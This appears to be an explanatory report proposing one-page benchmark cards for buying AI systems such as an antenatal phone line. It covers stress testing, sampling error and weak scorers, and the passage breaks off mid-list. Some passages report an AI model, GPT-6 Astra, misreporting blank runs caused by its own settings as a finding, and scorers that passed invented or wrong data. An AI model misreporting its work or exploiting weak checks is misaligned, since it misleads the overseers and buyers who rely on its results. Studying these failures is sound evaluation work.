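# Benchmark cards for AI procurement: a standard summary of evaluation conditions, worst-case results and rollout readiness

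## What is a benchmark card, and what does it tell a buyer?

A benchmark card is a one-page summary of how one AI system performed in testing. It is for people who buy or fund such systems but will not read a technical appendix. A health ministry's purchasing committee might use one, or a donor deciding whether to pay for a second year. The card gives results under good and bad conditions, the result for the users who fared worst, the strength of the evidence, and a recommendation on how widely to deploy the system. All cards share a standard layout, so a reader who has learned to use one can use the next. Wadhwani AI Global, an organisation that builds AI systems for public services in developing countries, proposed this form of card in May 2026, and nobody has yet tried it in a real purchase.

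### Benchmarks, leaderboards and procurement

A benchmark is a repeatable test. *BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a dataset, a set of metrics, and the processing steps before and after scoring. In the simplest case, the dataset is a list of questions with known answers and the metric is the share that a model gets right. The processing steps can change scores because they include decisions such as whether "twelve" and "12" count as the same answer. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their benchmark scores.

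Procurement is how an organisation buys things. A government typically describes what it needs, invites bids, compares them against stated criteria, signs a contract and checks what arrives. The Center for Global Development's *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services* puts public procurement in low- and middle-income countries at 13% of GDP on average, or roughly $5.4 trillion a year. Products that use AI are a small share of that spending today, though the share will probably grow.

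Vendors can easily include a leaderboard score in a bid, but it is weak evidence for a purchasing decision, mostly because the buyer is buying more than a model.

Suppose a ministry wants a telephone line that answers antenatal (pregnancy-related) questions in local languages. A speech recogniser turns the caller's speech into text. A search step then finds relevant passages in approved medical guidance, and a language model uses them to write a reply, an arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A synthetic voice reads out the reply, and fallback rules determine when to bring in a nurse instead. The *system under test* consists of the language model, the way the line captures the caller's voice, the retrieval, the interface and the fallback rules, whereas the leaderboard score covers only the language model.

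Each part can have its own score, called a *component metric*. The usual one for a speech recogniser is the word error rate, which is the number of words the recogniser got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words the caller said. A *workflow metric* covers the whole task, for example the share of calls that end in a correct answer or referral. A system can do well on a component metric and still fail the task. If a caller asks a twenty-word question that includes "I am not bleeding", and the recogniser drops only the "not", the word error rate for that question is 1/20, or 5%, but the reply will be about the wrong problem.

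Small component errors also compound. If the line has four steps that each work 95% of the time, the failures are independent, and any one failure spoils the call, then the workflow succeeds in about 81% of calls (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). The actual rate can be higher, since a caller may repeat a question or a nurse may rescue a call after the software fails. The buyer therefore cannot work out the workflow result from the component scores, and somebody has to measure it directly.

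### How far a score can drift from the purchased system

The software around a model can greatly change its score on a single benchmark. In October 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation recorded two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's test built on abstract grid puzzles. According to the news site EconoTimes (2026), the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the program that presents the puzzles and passes back the model's moves) and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's own set-up. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher score. The harness may not account for the whole gap, because the two runs may also have differed in how much reasoning effort the model could use. A buyer who saw only the 99.9% score would not know which of the two set-ups was on offer.

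*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports a randomised study of users that comes close to the antenatal case. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, and 1,298 people in the UK had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants had help from a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

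When the researchers gave the scenarios straight to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using those same models named one in less than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than the control group. The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. First, participants often described their symptoms incompletely. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message contained only part of the information the model needed. Second, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, depending on the model, but participants left many of these correct suggestions out of their final answers.

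Standard benchmarks did not predict how well people would do when using the models. Bean and colleagues matched questions from medical licensing exams to the topics of their scenarios, and the models' scores on those questions were largely uncorrelated with people's results. Simulations in which a second language model played the patient predicted those results only slightly better.

All three models in that experiment are old, so a buyer should not apply the percentages to current ones. But newer models still show a gap between test scores and usable work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI models on the routine work of their research group, Epoch AI, by the standards the group applies to its staff. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average, but the group would have rejected or revised every piece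 of the two models' work if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the blanks as a finding about the models it was testing.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, had the same outcome. None of the six models met the group's standard for employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index of benchmark performance. The figures don't carry over from research work in a well-equipped office to a rural phone line, but in either setting a model can rank first and still fall short of what a particular buyer needs.

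Leaderboards may also omit the buyer's users. *Position: AI Leaderboards Are Underserving the Global South* (2026) lists existing high-quality regional benchmarks, including IndicSUPERB and MILU for India, IrokoBench for Africa and AlGhafa for Arabic. The global leaderboards leave them out, and no rule requires them to be included. The paper attributes this more to how institutions run leaderboards than to a shortage of data. It argues that commercial pressure gets a leaderboard corrected when its faults hurt paying customers in rich countries, but that customers elsewhere have less leverage.

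A ministry cannot yet simply pick a better benchmark, though perhaps it will be able to one day. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) used an expert-validated, AI-assisted procedure to review 1,304 papers on benchmarks for AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision). They looked for benchmarks that report cost and fairness as well as accuracy, and whose tasks form a whole process, resemble real work and reflect public-sector conditions. No benchmark met all the criteria. They insisted on whole processes because reviews of two failed government automation projects, the Dutch benefits case and Michigan's MIDAS system, often found that officials had focused on the decision itself and neglected the steps before and after it.

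### The Wadhwani proposal

*Benchmarking AI for low-resource contexts* (Pant, Shah and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same complaint and proposes that evaluators test the deployed system under the conditions in which people will use it, then report the results on one page. The paper is written for procurement committees, donors and policy reviewers. It covers speech systems, chat systems (including those that use RAG) and vision systems.

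The proposal divides an evaluation into three layers:

- **Component.** How well does each technical part work? For the antenatal line this would include the word error rate of the speech recogniser and how often the search step finds the right passage.
- **Workflow.** Does the user get what they came for? Here the relevant figure is the share of calls that end in a correct answer or referral.
- **Operating conditions.** What was going on around the system during the test? Pant and colleagues have in mind noisy input, intermittent connections, cheap hardware and code-switching, which is the habit of moving between languages within a conversation. They add domain shift, meaning that the cases in the field differ from those on which the developers built the system.

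Engineers need the component scores to find out why calls fail. For a purchasing committee, a workflow result is much more useful than a word error rate, provided that the committee knows the test conditions. A 90% success rate is harder to achieve in a crowded clinic than in a quiet office.

Pant and colleagues also set seven requirements for reporting. The third is that evaluators should report on severe conditions as well as normal and difficult ones, but the card has no field for a severe result. They also call for evaluators to document how a system handles its failures and where people oversee it, and they oppose reducing results to a single aggregate score. Speech, chat and vision systems fail in different ways, so each class of application should have its own evaluation profile, presented in a shared report format. A committee could then compare two antenatal lines directly, but could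 compare an antenatal line with an X-ray reader only more loosely, by asking how much each system's performance drops when conditions get worse and who is affected.

The card has eleven fields, including the six in this table.

| Field | What the entry contains |
|---|---|
| Reference result | Performance under clean or normal conditions |
| Stressed result | Performance of the same workflow under disclosed difficult conditions, such as noise or a weak network |
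| Worst-subgroup result | The lowest result for any tested group of users or site |
| Failure handling | What happens when the system cannot give a sound answer, for instance a handover to a person |
| Evidence status | Where the system's testing took place: lab only, pilot validated or multisite validated |
| Rollout recommendation | The verdict: not ready, pilot only, constrained rollout or scale candidate |

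The word "disclosed" in the second row matters because a vendor who can choose the difficult conditions and keep them secret can produce almost any stressed result. "Difficult conditions" could mean a fan in the corner or a marketplace at noon. The worst-subgroup result in the third row is the lowest that the testers observed among the groups they tested, and an untested group could do worse.

On a benchmark card, a system's performance includes how it handles failure, which is unusual for a benchmark. Many tests score a refusal to answer as a wrong answer. In a health service, however, the best response can be *abstention*, where the system declines to answer or hands the case to a person, as long as someone is available to take over.

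The card's authors know the field, but someone without a product to sell should check its design. Wadhwani Foundation's *Wadhwani AI Global Targets Africa, Latin America with Healthcare, Education Solutions* names two of them, Nakul Jain and Aakash Pant, as the organisation's chief executive and lead engineer. It also describes related work in India, including a reading assessment that over 6 million schoolchildren have taken and a tool that screens for tuberculosis from the sound of a cough. People who have put such tools into schools and clinics have good reason to care about weak networks. But the organisation develops AI systems as well as advising governments on AI strategy, so its own products might one day be reported on the card it designed. This doesn't prove bias, and most reporting standards need input from people who build the products.

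No one has yet tested whether a committee makes better purchases with a benchmark card than without one. Pant and colleagues leave empirical validation to future work and call for pilots with speech, chat and vision systems in a range of low-resource settings. Until those pilots are run, the nearest substitute for direct evidence is user studies of some related documents.

### Other cards with similar names

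Benchmark cards are easy to confuse with several other cards in AI research that have almost identical names. Pant and colleagues add to the confusion by captioning their own table of fields "model card".

A 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced the **model card**, which documents a trained model and is usually written by the model's developer. A benchmark card instead covers a whole system in a particular setting.

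**BenchmarkCards**, written as one word, are the easiest to confuse with the Wadhwani card. Sokol and colleagues designed them to describe what a test measures, where its data came from, how to calculate the score and what the test's limits are. A BenchmarkCard can help a researcher choose a test, but it doesn't record how a vendor's product performed.

**Evaluation Cards**, proposed in *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), combine information about a benchmark, a particular test run and the model in one record, so that a reader can trace a published score back to its source. (EvalCards are a separate proposal, which the paper compares with its own.) Reuel, Chim and colleagues have applied the format to public results for thousands of models, which makes it useful for checking a vendor's claim about a model but much less useful for judging a phone line.

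In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) want auditors to report who they are, what they examined and how, what access they had, who paid them and who reviewed the work.

A buyer might want several of these at once. For instance, an Audit Card would help the buyer judge whether a favorable benchmark card came from a tester with no stake in the result.

### A completed card

The card below is **invented**, and its numbers don't come from any real product or trial. It is a shortened card for the antenatal line in the earlier example.

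| Entry | Antenatal telephone line (invented example) |
|---|---|
| System under test | Telephone line that answers antenatal questions in local languages |
| Workflow metric | Share of calls that end in a correct answer or referral |
| Reference result | 920 of 1,000 calls (92%) |
| Stressed result | 936 of 1,200 calls (78%), from 12 language-and-site groups of 100 calls each |
| Worst-subgroup result | 61 of 100 calls (61%), under stress |
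| Failure handling | Hand over to a nurse |
| Evidence status | Pilot validated, one district |
| Rollout recommendation | *Blank for now* |

About 8 calls in 100 fail under normal conditions, 22 in 100 under difficult conditions, and 39 in 100 in the worst group. A ministry that had seen only the 92% figure might plan its nurses' hours around 8 failed calls in 100 and then have to handle nearly three times as many.

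The stressed average also hides how far the worst group falls below the others. The other eleven groups succeeded in 875 of 1,100 calls, or just under 80%, while the worst group, a single combination of language and site, was almost 19 points lower. The cause could be how well the recogniser handles the language or the phone signal at the site. It could also be partly luck, since the group had only 100 calls. The card gives the committee a reason to ask the vendor about the cause.

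A rival bid might score 95% under normal conditions and 70% under the same stress. It would rank above the first line on a leaderboard of results under normal conditions. But in a district where bad connections are common, it would fail 30 callers in 100, compared with 22 for the first line.

The committee should check the definition of success as closely as the numbers. If the vendor counts every handover to the nurse as a "referral", it can raise its score by handing over more calls, and a line that passed every caller to the nurse would score close to 100% without saving anyone any work. Handovers also depend on a nurse having time to answer. The pilot took place in one district, and the committee can't assume from the card that the next district has the same staffing.

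The rollout recommendation comes later because it depends on both the results and the *floors*, the minimum acceptable results, which somebody has to set before the scores are known. For the worst group, this line would meet a floor of 60 correct calls in 100 but not a floor of 65.

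## What does the result under normal conditions mean?

The invented card reports 920 successful calls out of 1,000 for the antenatal line under normal conditions. That 92% is for one version of the line, tested on one set of calls and marked in one way. If the vendor changes any of these, the figure may no longer apply. A rival's 95% may come from easier calls or more lenient marking, in which case the buyer can't use the two figures to rank the bids.

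### What the tester has to fix

A reader can interpret a reference result only if the tester fixed and recorded six things. The entries below are invented, like the card.

| What to fix | A usable entry for the antenatal line |
|---|---|
| System version | Release 2.3, with the exact versions of the speech recogniser and language model inside it |
| Task set | Recorded calls, sampled at random from one month of the pilot |
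| Prompt and settings | The standing instructions to the language model, its limit on reply length, and its temperature (how much its answers vary from run to run) |
| Surrounding software | Search over approved guidance, two retries if the recogniser fails, then handover to a nurse |
| Scoring rule | A midwife marks each call; a handover counts as a success only if the caller needed a nurse |
| Number of cases | 1,000 calls, each run once |

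The card that Pant and colleagues propose covers part of this. It has fields for the exact version, including major third-party components, and for the system boundary, meaning the modules included in the test. It also has fields for the intended use, the type of application and the deployment context (region, frontline user, device and connection), so a reader can judge whether the tester chose sensible tasks. But it has no field for the prompt, the scoring rule or the number of cases. Vendors could put these in the supporting documents meant to accompany the card, but the card exists because committees don't read such documents. The scoring rule and the number of cases should be on the card, since they would take only two lines.

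*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a stricter checklist from another field. It lists what AI developers should report when they test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, including the number of test items, the scoring method, the exact model version, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the result. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and found that none fully described how the testers had prompted and set up the model.

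One of their examples shows how the answer format can hide a difference between models. OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of virology troubleshooting when they had to pick a single correct answer. When the test's makers asked for every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format, but a reader who didn't know about the harder version would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1.

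A scoring rule can also fail to check whether the task was done correctly. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) examines the test code for all 25 public tasks in one part of APEX-SWE, a benchmark of software work. In 13 of them, an AI agent could hand in wrong data and still pass every test. One task asks for a script that uploads a list of users to a storage service. Six tests check that the script runs and that a non-empty file arrives in the right place, but none compares the file with the original list. The antenatal line would have the same problem if its scoring rule counted a referral whenever the software created a referral record, even if the record named the wrong clinic.

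### Why a better recogniser can mean worse calls

A vendor might put the speech recogniser's word error rate on the card instead of the share of successful calls, because the error rate is much easier to measure. An experiment with a real antenatal service suggests that the committee should reject this substitution.

*FormBharo* (Dalmia, Midha and Doshi, 2026) tests a telephone agent that enrols Hindi-speaking mothers in an antenatal and postnatal care programme. A recogniser transcribes the caller's speech, and a language model picks out the answers. Fixed rules then check them (a phone number must have ten digits, for example) and choose the next question. The researchers assembled 960 simulated calls from recordings by five native speakers, some in good conditions and others with background noise, a different microphone distance or a changed pace. Their workflow metric was the share of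 form fields that were correct at the end of the call, a more lenient measure than the share of calls with a perfect form.

| Recogniser | Word error rate | Word error rate, ignoring harmless differences | Form fields correct (median of 11 language models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova-3 | 0.826 | 0.104 | 85.5% |
| Scribe v2 | 0.835 | 0.062 | 91.8% |
| Saaras v3 | 1.007 | 0.074 | 90.7% |

Nova-3 had the lowest ordinary word error rate but produced the worst forms. That rate counts every difference in the written text, including "Laxmi" for "Lakshmi", and can exceed 1 because added words count as errors. The measure in the third column excludes mismatches that a language model judges to preserve the meaning or the sound. The three recognisers rank in the same order on this measure as on completed forms.

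Even with a better component metric, errors interact in later steps. GPT-5.5 was the best of the 11 language models at picking out answers from perfect transcripts, at 99.8%, but it came tenth on completed forms with Scribe v2's real transcripts. The fixed rules also corrected some errors, such as numbers that Gemini 3 Flash returned as text. It lost marks for these, but with perfect transcripts all its forms were correct.

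GLM-5.1 is the most worrying case for a buyer. It got 90.9% of form fields right with Saaras v3 but only 58.7% with Scribe v2, although Scribe v2 was the better choice for most of the other models. A vendor using GLM-5.1 who switched from Saaras to Scribe in good faith, because of the averages, could have made the service much less accurate. This is why the version entry has to name the third-party parts.

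An average error rate can also hide errors in the words that matter most, such as a date or a dose in an antenatal call. *AfriVox-v2* (2026), a benchmark of African speech recognition, shows that systems with similar overall error rates can differ a lot on specialist subjects, and that even the best ones often get names and numbers wrong.

Even a workflow metric leaves out part of the caller's experience. *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (2026) cites τ-Voice, a test that uses simulated conversations, in which the agent that completed the most tasks also interrupted users the most. It is also important to record the reference calls carefully because, according to the same paper, a tester can measure the effect of noise only by running matching tasks with and without it.

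### How much of the score comes from the model?

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed how much a result can change with the surrounding software. In September 2026, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues asked in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* whether one benchmark's score depended on the model at all.

ComtradeBench, which its creators audited themselves, requires an agent to download pages of trade records from an unreliable service, retry failed downloads, remove duplicates and submit a clean set. Kimi and Claude each scored 97.5 out of 100 on the published leaderboard, and a simple script with no AI scored 96.8.

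The audit found two faults. First, the scaffold (the software around the model) handled retries, removed duplicates and made the submission, so the model had almost nothing to decide. Second, the scorer checked the layout of the submission and the agent's own account of its work, but never compared the records with the correct ones. A set of invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the true set, and an empty file with neat documentation scored 0.648.

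Each fault hid the other. When Zhang and colleagues corrected only the scorer, all seven models in that trial still tied, because the scaffold had submitted identical files for them. When they let the models make the decisions but kept the old scorer, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.523 on submissions that were entirely wrong. With both faults fixed, scores for the eight models in the main experiment ranged from 0.974 (Claude Fable 5) to zero (Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B).

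A ministry is buying the whole system, so if callers get correct answers, it has what it paid for, even if the scaffold is responsible for them rather than the model. Zhang and colleagues accept that a score can measure the model and software together, provided that the scorer checks real outcomes. But the ministry shouldn't pay extra for a famous model because of that score. It should also ask how a plain alternative, such as a recorded keypad menu, would do on the same calls, because the line's 92% is less impressive if the menu scores 90%.

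The score also reflects the scaffold used to run the model. Zhang and colleagues ran three models on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, with each of its four built-in scaffolds. The same model's score varied by up to 0.267 between scaffolds, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the top-scoring model changed with the scaffold. The size of the effect is uncertain because each combination was tested on only 15 tasks and the differences weren't statistically significant.

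### Why the choice of tasks can change the winner

Even if two vendors fix all the evaluation conditions properly and use sound scoring rules, their results can mislead buyers if the test tasks are unlike the buyers' own.

In November 2026, Epoch AI tested GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks from its own work, with people grading the output by hand. Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher, although the two scored about the same on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. A buyer with similar work who relied on the index would have seen little difference between them.

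The 17 points do not show which model is better at work in general. The October round of the test had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). With so few tasks, one that went from complete failure to full marks would move the average by nine points. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on a different set of 206 professional tasks, also in November. Kan and colleagues deliberately left out government work to focus on the fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, so they were not writing with a health ministry in mind.

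A single index can hide such reversals. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down Epoch's index for two slightly older models. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but trailed it on software engineering, 164 to 167.

Buyers could remedy this by testing on their own tasks, but Hudson's *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026), written at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, explains why even a large bank finds that hard. Each model must pass security and supplier checks before anyone can test it, new models arrive faster than staff can examine them, and the tests need upkeep as the work changes. Hudson instead sorts 452 public benchmarks by the kind of work they resemble, to screen models before a proper internal evaluation. Hudson found no public benchmarks for physical or managerial work. A ministry choosing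 between two or three telephone lines has a much smaller job than a bank screening 288 models, so testing on its own calls may be more realistic than Hudson's account suggests.

### What vendors usually leave unreported

Testers mostly don't record the conditions behind their scores, at least in public. In June 2026, Reuel and colleagues published an audit of about 101,900 reported results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They used their Evaluation Cards format to combine results from leaderboards, evaluation software and community contributions, and matched up different names for the same model or test. They then checked what information accompanied each score.

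**Settings.** Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic fields needed to rerun the test. For ordinary benchmarks, these fields are temperature and maximum output length. Where a developer and an outside tester had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developer's entries included none of these fields, and the outside tester's included 16.6% of them on average. A buyer comparing two vendors' public scores will therefore rarely be able to tell whether the settings matched. Even maximum output length can matter, as it did for the blank answers that Hong and colleagues found.

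The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation the researchers looked for, equivalent to about three of 28 fields. Scores were nearly always present, but explanations of what the test measures, whom it is for and where it falls short were usually missing. A buyer who sees the same benchmark on two cards still knows little about whether it suits the purchase, and should ask both vendors for a sample question and the scoring rule.

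Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so a buyer who doubts a vendor's figure will seldom find another to check it against. It also matters who reported the result, and the evidence status entry only partly shows this.

The audit compared 181 groups of results in which several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model. In 94 of those groups (51.9%), the scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold. If different testers produced two vendors' cards, a gap of a few points may reflect differences between the testers as much as between the products.

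The last figure is the least reliable. The 181 groups are a tiny part of the record, and people may be more likely to repeat a test when they already distrust the score. The threshold also ignores sampling error. If two honest testers each drew 100 fresh tasks for a system that succeeds 80% of the time, their scores would differ by more than five points about a third of the time by chance. Testers who use the same fixed questions, as many do, should disagree less. The audit covers public scores for models and leans towards English and the largest models, so it is not direct evidence about benchmark cards. It does suggest that vendors will leave these details out unless the buyer asks for them.

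### How far could luck move 920 out of 1,000?

The 1,000 test calls are a sample of the calls that the line might receive, and another 1,000 would give a slightly different score. If the calls are independent and the tester chose them at random, the standard error of a success rate *p* from *n* calls is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here that is √(0.92 × 0.08/1,000), or about 0.0086. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from 90.3% to 93.7%. If the tester repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the line's true success rate on calls of this kind.

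With only 100 calls, the same 92% would have an interval of roughly 87% to 97%, so the card should include the number of cases. That number also affects comparisons between bids. The rival line in the earlier example scored 95% under normal conditions. If both vendors tested 1,000 calls, the interval for the three-point gap is about 0.8 to 5.2 points, so the rival is probably better on such calls. With 100 calls each, the interval is about −4 to 10 points, and the committee can't tell which line is better.

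A thousand calls may also provide less evidence than the number suggests. Suppose 50 volunteers made 20 calls each. If the recogniser handles one volunteer's accent poorly, that volunteer's calls will tend to fail, so the calls aren't independent. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between calls from the same person, the 1,000 calls carry about as much information as 345 independent ones (1,000 divided by 1 + 19 × 0.1), and the interval widens to about 89% to 95%. The 960 calls in the FormBharo experiment came from just five speakers, which is fine for comparing components but weak evidence about mothers in general.

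Repeated runs matter too, since an AI system may succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time. Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4o succeed in 14 of 30 attempts at one duplicate-removal task. A tester who kept the best of several attempts would have reported a success.

### Errors that the interval does not cover

The interval of 90% to 94% accounts only for chance in which calls were sampled. Other errors can be larger, and sampling more calls of the same kind won't reduce them.

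Unrepresentative tasks are probably the most common problem. Suppose 800 of the test calls were simple questions, of which the line got 776 right (97%), and the other 200 were difficult ones, of which it got 144 right (72%), for a total of 920 out of 1,000 (92%). If half of the real callers have difficult questions, the line will succeed about 84.5% of the time, far below the bottom of the interval, even though the test results were counted correctly.

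Marking errors distort the result similarly. If the marker wrongly passes a quarter of the failed calls and makes no other mistakes, a measured success rate of 92% means the true rate is about 89%.

Another problem is test leakage, where a model has seen the test questions, or very similar ones, during training. Its score then partly reflects memory, and it will do worse on new questions. Leakage is hard to detect from outside. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) tried to check ten benchmarks by comparing models released before and after each benchmark came out, but for seven of them the data contained no earlier models to compare. A fallback method, which grouped models by calendar year, could test nine benchmarks and flagged six. A flag is a sign that a benchmark behaves differently for different groups of models, but it doesn't prove that anyone trained on the answers.

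Using new questions is the best protection against testing a model on material from its training data. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's ability to exploit software flaws, it worried that the training data might have included older flaws, so it built an additional test from flaws of the previous three months.

Test calls for a telephone line can also leak in a simpler way. If the vendor's engineers have the calls, they can adjust the prompt and the fallback rules until those calls succeed, without retraining any model. The ministry can prevent this by recording new calls once the vendor has frozen the version, and keeping them private until the day of the test. It could use 300 independent calls rather than another thousand, and a result of 92% would still be accurate to about three percentage points either way.

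## How should performance under difficult conditions be measured?

The invented antenatal line succeeded in 936 of 1,200 calls (78%) under difficult conditions. This figure needs the same supporting details as the reference result, and the tester also has to decide how to make the calls difficult.

### The mandatory stress tests

Pant and colleagues list mandatory stress tests for three kinds of system. They justify each list as a whole on the grounds that devices, networks and recording conditions vary more in low-resource settings and so affect results more. The table gives a likely cause of failure for each test.

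| System | Stress test | How it can cause a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Several levels of background noise | Noise can mask short words such as "not" |
| Speech | Several microphones or phones | A cheap microphone distorts speech before it reaches the software |
| Speech | A range of speakers | The recogniser's training data may include few voices like the caller's |
| Speech | Code-switching | Many recognisers assume one language per utterance |
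| Speech | Packet loss, if a remote server does the recognition | Pieces of the caller's speech never arrive |
| Chat and search | Low bandwidth | Users give up before the reply loads |
| Chat and search | Request timeouts | The search returns nothing, and the model may answer without a source |
| Chat and search | Out-of-date or partly updated knowledge base | The system may quote withdrawn guidance |
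| Chat and search | Prompts in several languages | A question in one language may not match guidance written in another |
| Chat and search | Rare or time-sensitive questions | The guidance may not cover them, or the right answer may have changed |
| Image screening | Blur, glare and low light | The sign of disease may not be visible |
| Image screening | Compression and other image damage | Shrinking a file discards fine detail |
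| Image screening | Different devices and phone cameras | Colour and sharpness vary between cameras |
| Image screening | A change in how common the disease is | Where disease is rare, more of the alarms are false |
| Image screening | New sites | Clinics differ in equipment, patients and routine |
| Image screening | Different demographic groups | A good average can hide a badly served group |

The antenatal line needs both of the first two lists, because it recognises speech and also searches written guidance.

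The test that varies how common the disease is differs from the others because nothing is wrong with the images. Suppose a tool detects 90% of sick patients and correctly clears 90% of healthy ones. In a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, half of the people it flags are sick. At a village screening camp where 1% have it, only about one in twelve of the people it flags is sick.

Pant and colleagues base their lists partly on deployments in India. One deployed system screened for chronic lung disease from speech and coughs. Its scores were stable in controlled tests, but its predictions were more sensitive to conditions in the field. Pant and colleagues don't say how much more sensitive, so a buyer needs other evidence of how far performance can drop.

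### Where the methods come from

The proposal borrows its image tests from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). The paper introduced ImageNet-C, a fixed test meant to stop researchers from choosing whichever corruptions suited their own model. The test applies 15 types of corruption, including blur, fog and JPEG compression, to a standard set of photographs, each at five levels of severity.

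For each type, they calculate a corruption error:

Corruption error = (*E*₁ + *E*₂ + *E*₃ + *E*₄ + *E*₅) / (*A*₁ + *A*₂ + *A*₃ + *A*₄ + *A*₅)

Here *E*₁ to *E*₅ are the tested model's error rates at the five severities, and *A*₁ to *A*₅ are those of AlexNet, an older model used as a baseline. Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others. The average over all 15 corruption types is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and ResNet-50, a later model, scored 76.7%.

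A model can have a low mCE because it makes few errors on clean photographs, even if damage to the images greatly increases its error rate. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also calculate a relative version, which subtracts each model's clean error rate from every term. Suppose a model's error rates at five severities of fog are 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, and AlexNet's are 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The model's corruption error is 250/350, or 71%, so it looks better than AlexNet. But if their clean error rates are 20% and 45%, fog added 150 percentage points to the model's total and only 125 to AlexNet's, which gives a relative error of 120%. Among real models, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that accuracy improved a lot from AlexNet to ResNet but relative robustness hardly changed.

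Later researchers adopted the test. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports the mCE next to a plain average of the error rates and notes that research groups had prepared the test slightly differently.

Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024), in *Speech Robust Bench*, did something similar for speech recognisers, with 114 scenarios. Some use real recordings of meetings and dinner parties. Others add noise to clean speech at four levels, from barely noticeable (the speech has 10,000 times the power of the noise) to clearly audible (ten times). They control the noise because a natural recording may combine a poor microphone, a busy street and an unfamiliar accent, and a tester can't tell which of them caused an error. They measure degradation as the word error rate under stress minus the rate on clean speech.

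However, controlled damage may not resemble the changes a product meets in a new place. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) presents ten datasets with real differences between hospitals, cameras, regions or users. In one, a model trained to find tumours in tissue slides was right 93.2% of the time on new slides from the hospitals it was trained on, and 70.3% of the time on slides from a different hospital. The drops in *WILDS* are probably larger than usual, because it deliberately leaves out datasets where the change of setting made little difference. But it also cites earlier studies in which models that could handle artificial damage still failed on real changes of dataset, so a vendor's blur test can't replace a test at a second clinic.

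### What recent stress tests have found

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test to the antenatal line. Voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI handled 278 customer-service tasks, such as exchanging an order, with a simulated caller. They completed 31% to 51% of the tasks with clear speech, but only 26% to 38% when the researchers added background noise, a sudden sound about once a minute, 2% loss of audio, varied accents and interruptions. Google's agent completed 17% fewer tasks than it had with clear speech, and the other two completed 24% to 28% fewer. GPT-5, working in text, completed 85%. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so the size of the drop is now more useful to a buyer than the scores.

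The effect of a stress also depends on the language. Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, tested seven speech recognisers on recordings of real people in four languages. When they passed conversations through GSM, an old mobile-phone format, the average error rate rose from 19.9% to 22.9% in English and from 19.5% to 47.6% in Korean. A vendor's stress result in English is therefore weak evidence of how a system will perform on a phone line in Amharic or Hindi.

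Marilign, Molero and colleagues (2026), in *TeleASR-Amharic*, tested speech recognisers on Amharic and found that OmniASR-LLM-7B was the best on clean studio speech but a poor choice for a phone line. On a simulated modern phone connection, its word error rate rose from 31.6% to 84.3%, while a specialist Amharic model's rose from 40.6% to 49.3%.

For image systems, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, ran six stress tests on models that were leading at the time. All the questions came with medical images, and most were multiple choice. The tests were:

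- **Removing the image.** GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from *JAMA*. The small drop on *JAMA* doesn't show that GPT-5 is robust. It suggests that the text alone was enough to answer many of the questions.
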